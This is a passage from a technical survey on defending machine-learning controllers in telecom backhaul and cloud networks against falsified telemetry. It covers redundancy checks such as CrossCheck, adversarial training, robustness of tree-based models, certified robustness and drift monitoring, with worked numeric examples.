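| X, Y and Z | Y and Z confirm X's numbers | Y appears to receive 40 more than it sends, and Z 40 less |
| X, Y and Z, with a link from Y to Z | Y and Z also add 40 to the traffic between them | None among the counters; only the load predicted from demand disagrees |

An attacker who controls only X can make X's totals balance but cannot change the counts at the far ends of X's links. CrossCheck would also resolve this case correctly, because only X's counter clearly supports 120, while Y's counter, the demand prediction and the calculation at Y all support 80. Even the calculation at X mostly gives 80, because CrossCheck often uses Z's unaltered count in it.

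With three compromised routers in a loop, the false numbers agree everywhere. Both counters on the link to Y give 120, and the calculations at X and Y mostly do too, so the demand prediction is outvoted. The repair step would then replace a correct value with a false one. Redundancy raises the number of routers the attacker needs from one to three but offers little protection beyond that.

If three routers run the same software, one flaw may give an attacker access to all of them. Krentsel and colleagues discuss a similar problem with bugs and point out that operators already buy from several manufacturers and install updates in stages. An attacker might also bypass the routers and change the readings in the central telemetry store. CrossCheck makes this harder by keeping its own database, separate from the software that prepares the controller's inputs, but an attacker who reaches both can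 still make their data match.

Researchers have long known that balanced traffic totals do not prove that routers are behaving correctly. WATCHERS was an early method that used these totals to find misbehaving routers. In *Using Conservation of Flow as a Security Mechanism in Network Protocols*, Hughes, Aura and Bishop (2000) showed that attackers could defeat it because it did not sufficiently verify its assumptions. A later approach follows samples of the traffic through the network. In *Software-Defined Adversarial Trajectory Sampling* (2017), a central controller uses secure and redundant sampling to detect whether untrusted switches drop, inject, reroute or modify packets. The method cannot prevent this behaviour.

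### Microwave links

The rules for checking byte counters in a cloud network also apply to a backhaul link, but attenuation needs different checks. The simplest is to compare attenuation in the two directions of a link. Both signals pass through the same rain, usually at similar frequencies, so their attenuation should rise and fall together.

Suppose the radios at A and B both transmit at 20 dBm, B receives −50 dBm and A receives −51 dBm. The attenuation is 70 dB from A to B and 71 dB from B to A. If B falsely reports receiving −65 dBm, the attenuation from A to B appears to be 85 dB, and the 14 dB difference between the two directions exposes the error.

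An attacker who fully controls B can avoid this by reducing B's real transmit power to 6 dBm while still reporting 20 dBm. A then really does receive −65 dBm, and the attenuation appears to be 85 dB in both directions. One compromised radio can therefore make a healthy link look badly faded from both ends, but only by weakening the real signal in one direction.

Neighbouring links can provide further evidence of whether a reading is false, because rain tends to weaken them together. Kadota and colleagues found that forecasting errors could be 30% larger when methods ignored this connection. An operator would have to compare each link with its own dry-weather level, because normal attenuation depends on the link's length and frequency. The study did not test whether such comparisons expose false readings.

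Weather radar offers evidence from outside the network, and earlier work cited by Kadota and colleagues used it to predict attenuation. The two-route example shows how even a rough weather check can help. Suppose the operator rejects any pair of readings in which scaled attenuation and rainfall differ by more than 0.2. The dry day, the light rain and the storm all pass. In the storm, rainfall is 0.8, so an attacker who controls only the attenuation reading can lower it from 0.9 to 0.6 at most. The score is then

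0.48 + 0.35 + 0.24 − 1 = 0.07,

and the controller still moves the traffic to fibre. Without the check, a false reading of 0.5 would have kept the traffic on the failing link.

An attacker who also controls the rainfall reading could report 0.4 for attenuation and 0.6 for rainfall. The pair would pass the check, and the score would fall to −0.15. A check is therefore stronger if it uses a source that the model doesn't depend on, such as radar data when the model uses a weather station.

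### Fibre links and predicted signals

On a fibre link, the difference between the power sent at one end and the power received at the other should stay nearly constant. A sudden change may indicate a false reading, but a bent cable or dirty connector can also change the difference.

A more detailed check compares the received signal with a prediction of what it should look like. *Optical Layer and Quantum Digital Twins for Enhancing Secure Autonomous Network Operation* (Ruiz and Velasco, 2025) describes one such system, OCATA, from the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC) in Barcelona. An optical transmitter encodes data in the properties of light, and the received symbols form clusters when plotted. Noise spreads these clusters as the light travels. OCATA uses neural networks to predict the spread on a particular route, then compares the prediction with the real signal.

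The comparison can reveal an attacker who intercepts the signal at an intermediate site, alters the data and transmits a new signal. If the full route is 800 kilometres and the attacker is 720 kilometres along it, the new signal travels only 80 kilometres to the receiver, so its clusters are tighter than expected for the full route. OCATA would infer the shorter distance and warn the controller.

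Ruiz and Velasco then simulated an attacker who also alters the signal samples that OCATA analyses. A tool called HOCUS reshapes the samples so that the signal appears to have travelled the expected distance. Over a wide range of distances, OCATA's estimates stayed within the normal range, so the check missed the attack. Ruiz and Velasco conclude that the system needs additional ways to detect attacks on the data pipeline.

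The result comes from simulated optical routes much longer than most backhaul fibres, but the weakness is general, because an accurate prediction is useful only if the measurement it is compared with is genuine. Signatures applied at the receiver would reveal any change an attacker makes to samples between the receiver and OCATA, but if the attacker controls the receiver, the operator needs evidence from another device.

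### Trees and chains of sites

Backhaul often has less redundancy than a cloud provider's network, especially where sites connect to the core through one another. The readings from the two ends of a link can still be compared, but if they differ, there are fewer other routers whose readings could show which is correct.

Suppose site 1 sends its traffic through site 2, which adds its own and passes everything to the core. The core receives 130 units. Site 1 reports sending 120, but site 2 reports receiving 80 from site 1 and adding 50 of its own. If site 1's report is true, site 2 added only 10, and if site 2's report is true, site 1 sent only 80. Both cases match the core's total, so the operator knows that one report is false but not which one.

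An independent count of each site's traffic would settle the question. The cloud provider gets this count from its own computers at the edges of the network, which measure demand before the traffic reaches a router. A mobile operator doesn't control its subscribers' phones, but it could use the core's traffic records for each site, provided they don't come from the same backhaul counters.

Small networks also make CrossCheck's final test less reliable. If the path invariant holds on each link with probability p, and the test requires agreement on a share Γ of n links, Krentsel and colleagues show that the false positive rate is at most

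e^(−nD), where D = Γ ln(Γ/p) + (1 − Γ) ln((1 − Γ)/(1 − p)).

With p = 0.75 and Γ = 0.6, D is about 0.054. The limit is practically zero for 1,000 links, about 5% for 54 links and about 40% for 17 links, the number in the Gothenburg study. Lowering Γ would reduce false alarms but let more false demands pass. The formula also assumes that errors on different links are independent, an assumption an attacker can easily violate.

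In simulations on a research network with only 12 routers, CrossCheck missed more errors when some demands were too high and others too low, because the errors partly cancelled out on shared links. It detected close to 90% of cases when they amounted to about 10% of demand.

The counters at the two ends of a link agree more closely when the operator averages them over a minute or more, but the Gothenburg controller chooses routes every ten seconds. It would have to compare noisier readings or choose routes before the check is complete.

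### When true data look false

A check that rejects unusual data can cause harm in an emergency. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a disaster that affects many routers at once, when fixed limits may cause the operator's software to discard a correct report. On backhaul, a severe storm could weaken dozens of links within minutes. If the software rejected the new readings and kept the last accepted ones, the controller would continue to send traffic over links that no longer had the capacity to carry it.

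Comparing independent sources reduces this risk, because a real storm appears in several of them. High attenuation on neighbouring links, heavy rain on the radar and falling traffic counts at both ends support one another, even when each value is unusual. A fixed limit on the number of failing links would not account for this agreement.

But a real failure can also affect a single link. Deep fading accounted for only 11% of the outage windows that experts labelled for Musumeci and colleagues, and neighbouring links and weather data would not confirm most of the other causes. A rule that accepted a fade only when nearby links also faded would therefore reject many genuine faults. When a reading disagrees with these sources, it is safer to look for more evidence than to assume the reading is false.

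A power cut that stops a site's equipment also stops its telemetry, leaving fewer readings to compare when the operator needs them most. CrossCheck currently classifies each input as correct or incorrect, but Krentsel and colleagues note that it could easily be extended to give no verdict when too many signals are missing. This would be especially useful in a small backhaul network, where losing one site may remove half the evidence about a link.

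## Adversarial training and its limits

Data validation has to accept small errors. CrossCheck, for example, allows two byte counts to differ by up to 5%. Adversarial training aims to make false readings of that size harmless. It trains the model on worst-case altered inputs within a set limit on the size of the change, called the perturbation budget, so that no change within the budget alters the output. It does not address poisoning, because it relies on correct training labels.

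### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ with the smallest average loss on genuine examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a stricter goal:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

The maximum inside the brackets is the evasion attack described earlier, and the minimum outside is the training. The software alternates between them:

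1. It takes a small batch of training examples with their correct labels.
2. For each example, it uses projected gradient descent to look for the permitted change that most increases the current model's loss.
3. It adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered examples, keeping the original labels.
4. It moves to the next batch and computes new changes, because the worst change depends on the current parameters.

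If the loss stays small even for the worst permitted change, no attack within the budget can succeed. Projected gradient descent searches for that change but could miss it. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches found different changes, but the loss was nearly the same, which suggests that much worse changes are at least hard to find.

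On images of handwritten digits, a one-step attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. After adversarial training, the network scored 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested. On small colour photographs, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images from 95.2% to 87.3%, and the trained network scored only 45.8% under attack.

Two ways of saving computing time led to failures in these experiments. Networks trained against the one-step attack had no resistance to the iterated one when the perturbation budget was large. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against the iterated attack, the networks ended up giving the same answer to every input.

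### A margin of 0.16

Adversarial training of the two-route model needs no search for the worst-case input. An attacker who can change each reading by 0.1 can move the score by at most 0.16, so the goal of training is to keep every correct score at least 0.16 from zero. The scores for the light rain (−0.25) and the storm (0.31) already meet this condition.

The readings of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 do not withstand the attack, because the worst permitted change raises their score from −0.12 to 0.04 and moves the traffic to fibre. Training then adjusts the model until the altered readings also send the traffic to microwave. Lowering the constant from −1 to −1.05 is enough, since the original readings then score −0.17 and the altered ones −0.01. The storm still scores 0.26 and withstands the same attack.

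However, slightly heavier rain can produce the same readings as an attack. The original model would have moved that traffic to fibre, but the adversarially trained one leaves it on a fading link because training has made it less sensitive to both real and false fading.

Training can also reduce the weights. If it halves all three, the attacker can move the score by only 0.08. But if the constant stays at −1, the storm's score drops to −0.345 and the traffic stays on a link that is about to fail. If training halves the constant too, every score halves, and the same false readings still change the route. Smaller weights help only if the scores for storms and light rain stay far apart compared with how far an attacker can move them.

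### Decision trees

Musumeci and colleagues' best microwave failure classifier is a random forest, a type of model commonly used for tabular data. Each tree applies a series of threshold tests, such as whether attenuation exceeds 0.7. The output is constant between thresholds, so the gradient there is zero and doesn't show an attacker how to change the input. *SHIELD-IDS* (2026), a design for a network intrusion detector, cites this as a reason to add more tree-based models.

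An attacker does not need gradients, though. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many small trees, with ZOO and Square Attack. ZOO estimates slopes by changing each feature slightly and observing the output, while Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that increase the error. The study averaged accuracy over budgets from zero to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. On UNSW-NB15, a public set of network traffic records, XGBoost's accuracy was 0.974 without an attack, and averaged 0.886 under ZOO and 0.299 under Square Attack. On data about phishing websites, ZOO had almost no effect, so a test with ZOO alone would have made the model look secure.

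Zero gradients also make the usual adversarial training loop unusable for tree models. One alternative is to generate altered examples with a search method such as Square Attack, add them to the training data and retrain. Another is to change how each tree chooses its splits. Suppose the attacker can change attenuation by up to 0.1 and the tree is considering a threshold of 0.7. Any example with a reading between 0.6 and 0.8 could land on either side. A robust training method counts these examples on the side where they make the split worst, so it tends to choose thresholds with few examples nearby.

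*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) compared several of these methods on data from outside networking. The table combines some of its results with those of Rajhans and Khawarev.

| Model and data | Study | Accuracy without attack, before → after training | Accuracy under attack, before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, network intrusions | Rajhans and Khawarev | 0.964 → 0.957 | 0.184 → 0.340 |
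| Random forest, phishing | Rajhans and Khawarev | 0.977 → 0.973 | 0.769 → 0.720 |
| XGBoost, phishing | Rajhans and Khawarev | 0.981 → 0.980 | 0.372 → 0.755 |
| Random forest, malware | Gerlach and colleagues | 0.58 → 0.59 | 0.41 → 0.58 |
| Random forest, payment fraud | Gerlach and colleagues | 0.77 → 0.77 | 0.10 → 0.76 |
| Random forest, census incomes | Gerlach and colleagues | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.84 → 0.84 |

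Rajhans and Khawarev measure accuracy under attack by averaging it over many budgets under Square Attack, while Gerlach and colleagues compute it exactly for one budget per dataset. Gerlach and colleagues also use a robust method called Groot.

Adversarial training lowered these tree models' clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, but its benefit varied widely. The intrusion detector's average accuracy under attack roughly doubled, but the detector was still useless at larger budgets, where its accuracy was 0.32 at 0.167 standard deviations and 0.07 at 0.3. The phishing forest became slightly worse, perhaps because Rajhans and Khawarev trained it with too large a budget. All their figures come from single runs.

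The fraud result looks best but should be treated with caution. A model that gives the most common answer to every input scores the same with and without an attack, and Gerlach and colleagues suspect that some of their boosted models gained robustness partly in this way. They also set the attack budget so that it would overturn about 10% of an ordinary forest's correct answers, yet the ordinary forest in the table lost nearly 90% of its correct answers. A forest's settings may therefore matter almost as much as the training method.

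### Neural and mixed intrusion detectors

In the same study, neural networks lost more clean accuracy when trained for robustness. A small network's accuracy on the UNSW-NB15 data was 0.774, and it averaged 0.692 under the one-step attack. Adding one-step adversarial examples to its training raised the average by roughly 0.1 but reduced clean accuracy by 2–4%. The gain was somewhat smaller on network data than on phishing data.

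*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) reports that retraining network intrusion detection systems (NIDS) reduced the average success rate of attacks from 0.56 to 0.25 and raised balanced accuracy from 0.79 to 0.82. But the retrained models also had a new category, "adversarial", for altered attack traffic. They could improve by learning to recognise the particular alterations in their training data, and the results did depend on which alterations those were.

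*Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) combines adversarial training with a vote among several models. Together they detected 91% of attacks on the UNSW-NB15 data when another neural network had generated the alterations. The comparison models used neither method, so the result doesn't show how much the adversarial training contributed. One of them, which classifies each record by its nearest neighbours, lost less than one percentage point under the same kind of alteration without any defence.

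Choosing the training examples carefully may help adversarial training preserve accuracy on normal data. *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* (2025) describes detectors for in-vehicle networks. The detectors retrain only on the altered examples that are hardest to classify, reportedly with very little loss of accuracy.

None of these experiments used a model that diagnoses backhaul links or forecasts their condition. The experiments on forest-based intrusion detectors come closest, because a forest that classifies backhaul failures also works on a few dozen numerical features. But most attackers cannot set the signal power and errors that those features describe, whereas an intrusion detector's features describe traffic that the attacker sends.

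### Measured and certified robustness

A failed attack does not prove that every attack would fail. Measured robustness is the share of inputs that withstand the attacks someone has tried, so a stronger attack can only lower it. Certified robustness is the share for which a calculation proves that

f_θ(x + δ) = f_θ(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The certified figure can be too low, because a proof may take too long to find. The true value lies between the two.

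For the two-route model, the proof requires only one check, that the score is more than 0.16 from zero. The proof is harder for a forest, but a forest has a finite number of thresholds, so a solver can check every combination of threshold outcomes that the budget allows.

In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) tested three intrusion detectors that had received no adversarial training: a forest of decision trees and two neural networks. The attacker could change 42 of the 82 features, chosen because the sender of the traffic can influence them. With a budget of 0.2, which lets a typical feature almost double, the forest provably still detected at least 99.8% of altered attacks. With a budget of 0.5, which allows a fivefold change, it detected between 98.8% and 99.3%. The results for the neural networks were not backed by proofs. Under the strongest search attack,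 they detected 91% and 95% of altered attacks at a budget of 0.2, but only 19% and 67% at 0.5.

These forests resisted attack far better than the one Rajhans and Khawarev tested. The datasets and scaling differ, but Rajhans and Khawarev also let the attacker change every feature. Zaro suggests, but has not tested, that many of the forest's splits use features the attacker could not change, such as the server's replies. If so, the choice of features can protect a model as much as adversarial training does. A backhaul operator could test this by including readings from the far end of a link, which an attacker at the near end cannot alter.

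Certification can take a lot of computation. Gerlach and colleagues found that checking time grows very quickly with the depth and number of trees, and their most efficient robust forests took 10 to 100 times longer to check than to train. Exact proofs are infeasible for large neural networks, but randomised smoothing, which Rajhans and Khawarev credit to Cohen and colleagues, can be used instead. It classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer, which gives a guarantee that holds with high probability.

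A certificate also proves only that the output is stable, so a classifier that labelled every microwave outage "hardware failure" would get a perfect certificate even when the label was wrong. Zaro tested a related weakness by removing one family of attacks at a time from the training data. On average, the forest then detected 76% of the removed family and XGBoost only 40%, although both had withstood about 99.7% of alterations to known attacks. A certified model could likewise miss a new kind of backhaul fault.

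### Does the budget match the attacker?

All these figures depend on the perturbation budget, and Gerlach and colleagues note that earlier researchers appear to have chosen theirs arbitrarily. Researchers usually give every feature the same ε. This suits images, where all pixels are alike, better than telemetry, where an attacker who compromises one radio may falsify attenuation by a large amount and leave the rainfall reading unchanged.

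Training with the wrong budget can make a model easier to attack. In the two-route example, attenuation differs more between light rain (0.5) and the storm (0.9) than the other readings do. A model that used attenuation alone, with a threshold of 0.7, would withstand changes of almost 0.2 to all readings in both cases. The original model withstands only about 0.16 in light rain, so training with the same budget for every reading could produce the attenuation-only model instead. But an attacker who controls only the attenuation reading would then need to lower it by 0.2 during the storm to keep the traffic on microwave, compared with 0.39 for the original model.

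The reply is to derive a separate budget for each reading from the threat model. For weights w_i and budgets ε_i, the largest shift in the score is

|w₁|ε₁ + |w₂|ε₂ + |w₃|ε₃.

The earlier check that compares attenuation with rainfall means that an attacker who controls only attenuation can lower it by at most 0.3 in the storm, which shifts the score by 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The storm's score of 0.31 is therefore safe, but a score of 0.20 would not be, even though it lies outside the margin of 0.16. This data validation check sets the budget that adversarial training has to cover.

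Simple checks can also reject altered records that are inconsistent. Between 74% and 93% of Zaro's altered records broke a rule such as "bytes per second equals total bytes divided by duration". But when Zaro made the attacks obey these rules, they were about as effective as before. One neural network's worst-case detection rate rose from 91% to 94%, and the other's fell from 95% to 93%.

Sometimes the physical limit on an attacker's changes is large. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* argues that a compromised road sensor can report any speed within its range, but that the attacker needs the speeds to look plausible, so they must change smoothly and agree with neighbouring sensors. Adversarial training on small changes barely reduced the damage from false traffic jams built this way. Training on the false jams worked better, but a model that learns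 to discount them also discounts some real ones. The backhaul equivalent would be a false storm that moves from link to link, and a forecasting model that learned to ignore it could react too late to a real storm.

### Attackers who adapt

A defence can pass a test because the attack was badly chosen. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier defence with a reported accuracy of 70% against an attacker who was allowed to change each image enough to turn it plain grey. No classifier can recognise a plain grey image, so the attack used in the test must have missed this obvious solution.

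Attack settings can also give a misleading picture of an attack's strength. In Rajhans and Khawarev's experiments, the iterated attack at first seemed weaker than the one-step attack. On network data, the small neural network's average accuracy was 0.761 under ten steps of 0.01 and 0.713 under a single full step. With steps of 0.05, the iterated attack became the stronger one, lowering average accuracy to 0.679. They attribute the initial result to the way the method pulls changes back at the edge of the budget. A simpler explanation is that ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.1, while the budgets went up to 0.3.

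In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and plans around it. If the defence includes a detector, the attack must fool the model and the detector at the same time. The tester should also use several kinds of attack and keep giving them more time until the defence's results stop getting worse. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for this purpose, has shown that many published defences are weaker than claimed. For the forests, Zaro also used an exact solver after the search attacks.

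The road-traffic study tested the detector mentioned earlier, which compares neighbouring sensors, against an adaptive attacker. The forecaster receives the detector's suspicion score for each sensor as an extra input. The attacker had complete knowledge of both the detector and the forecaster and could compute gradients through them. Even so, the combination beat adversarial training on the same realistic attack in 13 of 15 pairings of model and dataset, with almost no loss on clean data. Its advantage was largest against an attack absent from its training. In a minority of cases, though, the attacker could exploit the added detector.

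This is the most promising recent result for forecasters because it reduces the conflict between ignoring false readings and reacting to real ones. It relies on evidence from neighbouring sensors, which a dense network of microwave links in one city could also provide, though a single chain of sites offers much less.

### When the training is worth its cost

*Defending Against Adversarial Attacks in 6G* (Sanon, Sant and Schotten, 2025), a study from the German AI research centre DFKI, concludes that most organisations should maximise accuracy rather than robustness, but it contains no accuracy experiments. It sorts 13 published attack methods by how feasible they are in mobile networks and recommends adversarial training and anomaly detection only against those it considers realistic. Query limits, for example, can stop attacks that need to query the model many times.

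The ranking is a weak guide to which attacks matter for backhaul. All five methods in the "realistic" group require full knowledge of the model, which Sanon and colleagues call the least practical condition. They classed the methods as realistic largely because these take little computation, but an attacker would still have to obtain the operator's model or build a good substitute.

Their argument about cost is more useful. They estimate that a robust model costs 100 to 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, before any regular retraining. That may hold for very large models. For smaller ones, adversarial training with ten attack steps per example takes roughly 11 gradient calculations instead of one. In Gerlach and colleagues' fraud experiment, training time rose from 0.3 to 2.5 seconds for a robust forest, although one robust boosting method took 47 minutes. A backhaul classifier with 35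 features is small enough that computing time should rarely decide whether to use adversarial training.

Lost accuracy is the more serious cost. Sanon and colleagues take an example from earlier work by Raff and colleagues, in which an ordinary model is right 95% of the time and 1% of its inputs are adversarial. If it gets all of those wrong, its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 0.99 = 94.05%.

A robust model has to do at least as well, so its clean accuracy must fall by less than one percentage point. If only one input in 10,000 is adversarial, the limit drops to 0.01 points, and almost any loss of clean accuracy outweighs the benefit of the training.

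This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but an attacker on backhaul would pick the moment when a wrong route does the most damage. If 1% of inputs are adversarial and each resulting error does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even accuracy falls to about 86%, assuming that the robust model is equally accurate with and without an attack. In the table of tree models, the three forests trained by Gerlach and colleagues nearly meet that assumption, but the network intrusion detector does not. The case for adversarial training is therefore stronger where a controller reroutes traffic without approval than where an engineer reviews the model's advice first.

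## Continuous monitoring and what follows an alarm

Data validation and adversarial training depend on choices engineers make in advance, such as the tolerance of a check or the size of a perturbation budget. But the network keeps changing as operators add sites and replace radios, and as subscribers change their habits. Continuous monitoring means watching a deployed model's inputs, outputs and errors for signs that the operator can no longer trust it.

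There is little long-term evidence on how well this works. Mehrnia and colleagues found that most studies of performance prediction train a model once and test it once. The few that deal with updating a model usually rely on one testbed or a narrow range of devices.

### What an operator can watch

| What to watch | Example on a microwave link | When it becomes available | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
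| Inputs | The spread of attenuation readings | At once | A change in what the same readings mean |
| Outputs | The share of outages that the model classifies as deep fading | At once | Errors that leave the shares about the same |
| Uncertainty | Disagreement among several versions of the model | At once | Errors on which all versions agree |
| Error | Forecast attenuation minus measured attenuation | After 50 seconds for a short forecast, after days for a diagnosis | Errors hidden by false measurements |

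Error is the most direct of the four, but it depends on a trustworthy measurement of what happened. An attacker who controls a radio can falsify both the readings that go into a forecast and the later reading that the operator compares with it. The error then stays small even though the forecast and the later reading are both wrong.

### Two kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the data, or in the relation between the data and the correct output. If x stands for the readings and y for the correct answer, the probability of seeing them together is

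P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x).

P(x) describes how often each combination of readings occurs. P(y|x) describes which answer is correct for given readings. Either can change without the other.

A change in P(x) often has a harmless cause. Tziouvaras, Bertalanič and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks*, compared Bluetooth signals in a campus park in winter and spring. For the same transmitter position and receiver, received power ranged from −102 to −78 dBm in winter and from −108 to −82 dBm in spring, when the trees had leaves. Leaves can also weaken a microwave backhaul link if branches grow into its path.

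In the two-route example, P(y|x) changes if the operator installs a radio that keeps working through heavy rain. The storm's score is still 0.31, so the controller moves the traffic to fibre, even though microwave is now the correct route. The readings look the same as before, so no test of the inputs alone can detect the change.

*Machine Learning for QoS Prediction in Vehicular Communication* (Palaios, Vielhaus and colleagues, 2023) calls a change in P(y|x) "real" drift and a change in P(x) alone "virtual" drift. Virtual drift can still cause errors, because the new readings may lie in a range where the model had few training examples.

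### Comparing this month with last month

Two common tests for a change in P(x) compare a recent set of readings with a reference set. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test looks at the share of readings below each possible value and finds the largest gap between the two sets. The population stability index (PSI) sorts the readings into ranges and computes

PSI = sum over all ranges of (p − q) × ln(p/q),

where p and q are the shares of recent and reference readings in a range. By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no significant difference.

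Suppose 50% of last month's attenuation readings were low, 30% medium and 20% high, and this month's shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The PSI is

(−0.1) × ln(0.8) + 0 + 0.1 × ln(1.5) = 0.022 + 0.041 = 0.063,

which is below the limit. The largest gap for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is 0.1. With 400 independent readings in each month, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 4% of the time, so this test would report a change.

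The two tests disagree because the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test checks whether a difference is real, while the PSI measures how large it is. With enough telemetry, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detects almost any difference, however small. Palaios and colleagues also confirmed in their measurements that consecutive radio readings resemble one another, so 400 readings contain less evidence than 400 independent ones would. A test that assumes the readings are independent raises too many alarms.

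### A sequential test, step by step

A sequential test updates its result with every new value, so it doesn't have to wait for the end of the month. Palaios and colleagues used the Page-Hinkley test, which adds up small deviations until they become too large to be chance. It works as follows:

1. Subtract the average value and a small allowance δ from the new value.
2. Add the result to a running sum.
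3. Subtract the lowest value that the sum has reached so far.
4. Raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold λ.

The next table applies the test to the error of an attenuation forecaster. The normal average error is 0.4 dB, δ is 0.1 dB and λ is 1 dB. The example keeps the average fixed for simplicity, whereas Palaios and colleagues compute it from the data.

| Error (dB) | Error − 0.4 − 0.1 | Running sum | Lowest sum so far | Difference |
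|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 1.1 |

The sixth value triggers the alarm, although no single error is large. A smaller λ would trigger it sooner but cause more false alarms. An attacker who keeps the error at 0.5 dB never triggers the alarm, because the allowance cancels the increase every time.

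Palaios and colleagues applied the test to radio measurements from cars on a private 4G network near Nuremberg. With reference data from suburban driving, it raised 56 alarms on the motorway and 17 in the suburb, although nobody was attacking the network. The motorway alarms came from the change in surroundings, but the test raised alarms even in familiar surroundings. A backhaul link stays in one place, so it should cause fewer alarms, but its weather and traffic still change.

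### When the true answer comes late

Tests based on a model's error need labels, and labels for rare failures arrive slowly. In the urban data behind the failure predictor GenTrap, failures made up 0.06% of the daily records. At that rate, one link fails about once in four and a half years, so its own history is almost useless for checking the model. A network of 1,000 such links has about 18 failures a month. If the model's recall falls from 60% to 40%, it catches about seven a month instead of 11, a drop that could be due to chance.

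If an engineer replaces a part after a warning, nobody finds out whether the link would have failed, so the warning can't be labelled as right or wrong. Mehrnia and colleagues call for deliberate labelling of rare events, which for backhaul could mean having experts diagnose a random sample of outages every month as well as the suspicious ones.

Other researchers try to detect drift without new labels. In *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications*, Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues (2025) tested two new detectors, including CFPT. CFPT first trains a small helper model on the original labelled data. It then trains the helper further on new readings for which the deployed model is at least 90% confident, using that model's answers as labels. If the helper's F1 scores differ enough between the two stages, CFPT flags the deployed model for retraining.

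The more relevant of their two datasets contains 8,492 series of signal-strength readings from a wireless testbed, with artificial faults. The deployed model had learned three of the five categories. In five of the eight test batches, 15% to 30% of the series came from the other two categories. CFPT correctly classified all eight batches as changed or unchanged. The best older detectors, including Page-Hinkley, found four of the five changed batches and raised one false alarm on the three unchanged ones.

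On the other dataset, which uses signal strength to locate a transmitter, CFPT found eight of ten changed batches and raised no false alarms on 20 unchanged ones. The best older detector found seven and raised three false alarms.

These tests are too small to show how often CFPT would raise a false alarm in service. With no false alarms in three batches, the true rate could still be as high as 63%, and with none in 20 batches it could be as high as 14%. The changes tested were also entirely new categories, and a familiar fault whose readings change slowly could be harder to detect. CFPT uses the deployed model's confident answers as labels, so an attack that makes the model confidently wrong also corrupts those labels.

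### Sending doubtful diagnoses to an engineer

Monitoring can also single out individual answers. Ayoub, Di Cicco and colleagues, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Communication Networks*, did this for the 2,513 labelled windows of microwave failures that Musumeci and colleagues had used. They trained ten versions of a classifier with different random choices and measured how much the versions disagreed:

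knowledge uncertainty = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction).

H is entropy, which is 0 when a model puts all its probability on one cause and grows as the model spreads it over several. If two versions both give deep fading and extra attenuation a 50% chance each, the readings are ambiguous, but the knowledge uncertainty is 0 because the predictions match. If one version gives deep fading a 100% chance and the other gives extra attenuation a 100% chance, the knowledge uncertainty is high. This suggests that the training data contained too few similar cases.

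The system sends a diagnosis to an engineer when this value exceeds a threshold. The table shows the effect of different thresholds, assuming that the engineer corrects every error.

| Diagnoses sent to an engineer | Wrong diagnoses that remain |
|---|---|
| None | 6.56% |
| 1.8% | 5.05% |
| 4.2% | 4.00% |
| 6.3% | 3.06% |
| 9.1% | 2.25% |
| 16.1% | 1.01% |
| 46.7% | 0% |

Reviewing 32 of about 500 test windows removed roughly 18 errors, so more than half of the engineer's checks found a mistake. Further checks find errors less often, and removing the last errors would mean reviewing almost half of all diagnoses.

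Ayoub and colleagues also removed one cause of failure at a time from the training data. A window with the missing cause then had higher uncertainty than one with a familiar cause about 89% of the time. This difference is useful when ageing equipment starts to fail in new ways.

The study did not include an attacker. Readings that push all ten versions towards the same wrong cause would produce low uncertainty, so they would not be sent for review. An attacker might also create so many ambiguous cases that engineers stop looking at them carefully.

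### False alarms across a whole network

Even a monitor with a 1% false positive rate raises many false alarms when it checks often. At one check every five minutes, or 288 a day, it would raise about 2.9 false alarms a day on each link, or 2,880 across 1,000 links. If an engineer needs five minutes for each, checking them would take 240 working hours a day, or 30 people on eight-hour shifts. With one real attack a month, there would be about 86,000 false alarms for every true one.

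Requiring three alarms in a row on the same link reduces false alarms but delays detection by ten minutes. If the checks were independent, the false positive rate would fall to one in a million, or about two false alarms a week for the whole network. The actual improvement is smaller because the same rain can affect a dozen consecutive checks.

An operator can also group alarms. *Fast and Accurate Performance Analysis of LTE Radio Access Networks* (2016) describes a system called CellScope, which tests existing models on each new batch of data and looks for drops in accuracy. Because a problem at one base station affects only one model, drops across many models suggest a regional problem. On backhaul, an operator could similarly combine 40 alarms from neighbouring links during a storm into one report. The operator should still keep isolated alarms, because an attacker who controls a single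 router would cause an alarm of that kind.

Testing the network as a whole also reduces the number of alarms, and CrossCheck raised none in four weeks. However, this kind of test can miss a problem at a single site.

### Corruption that grows by 4% a week

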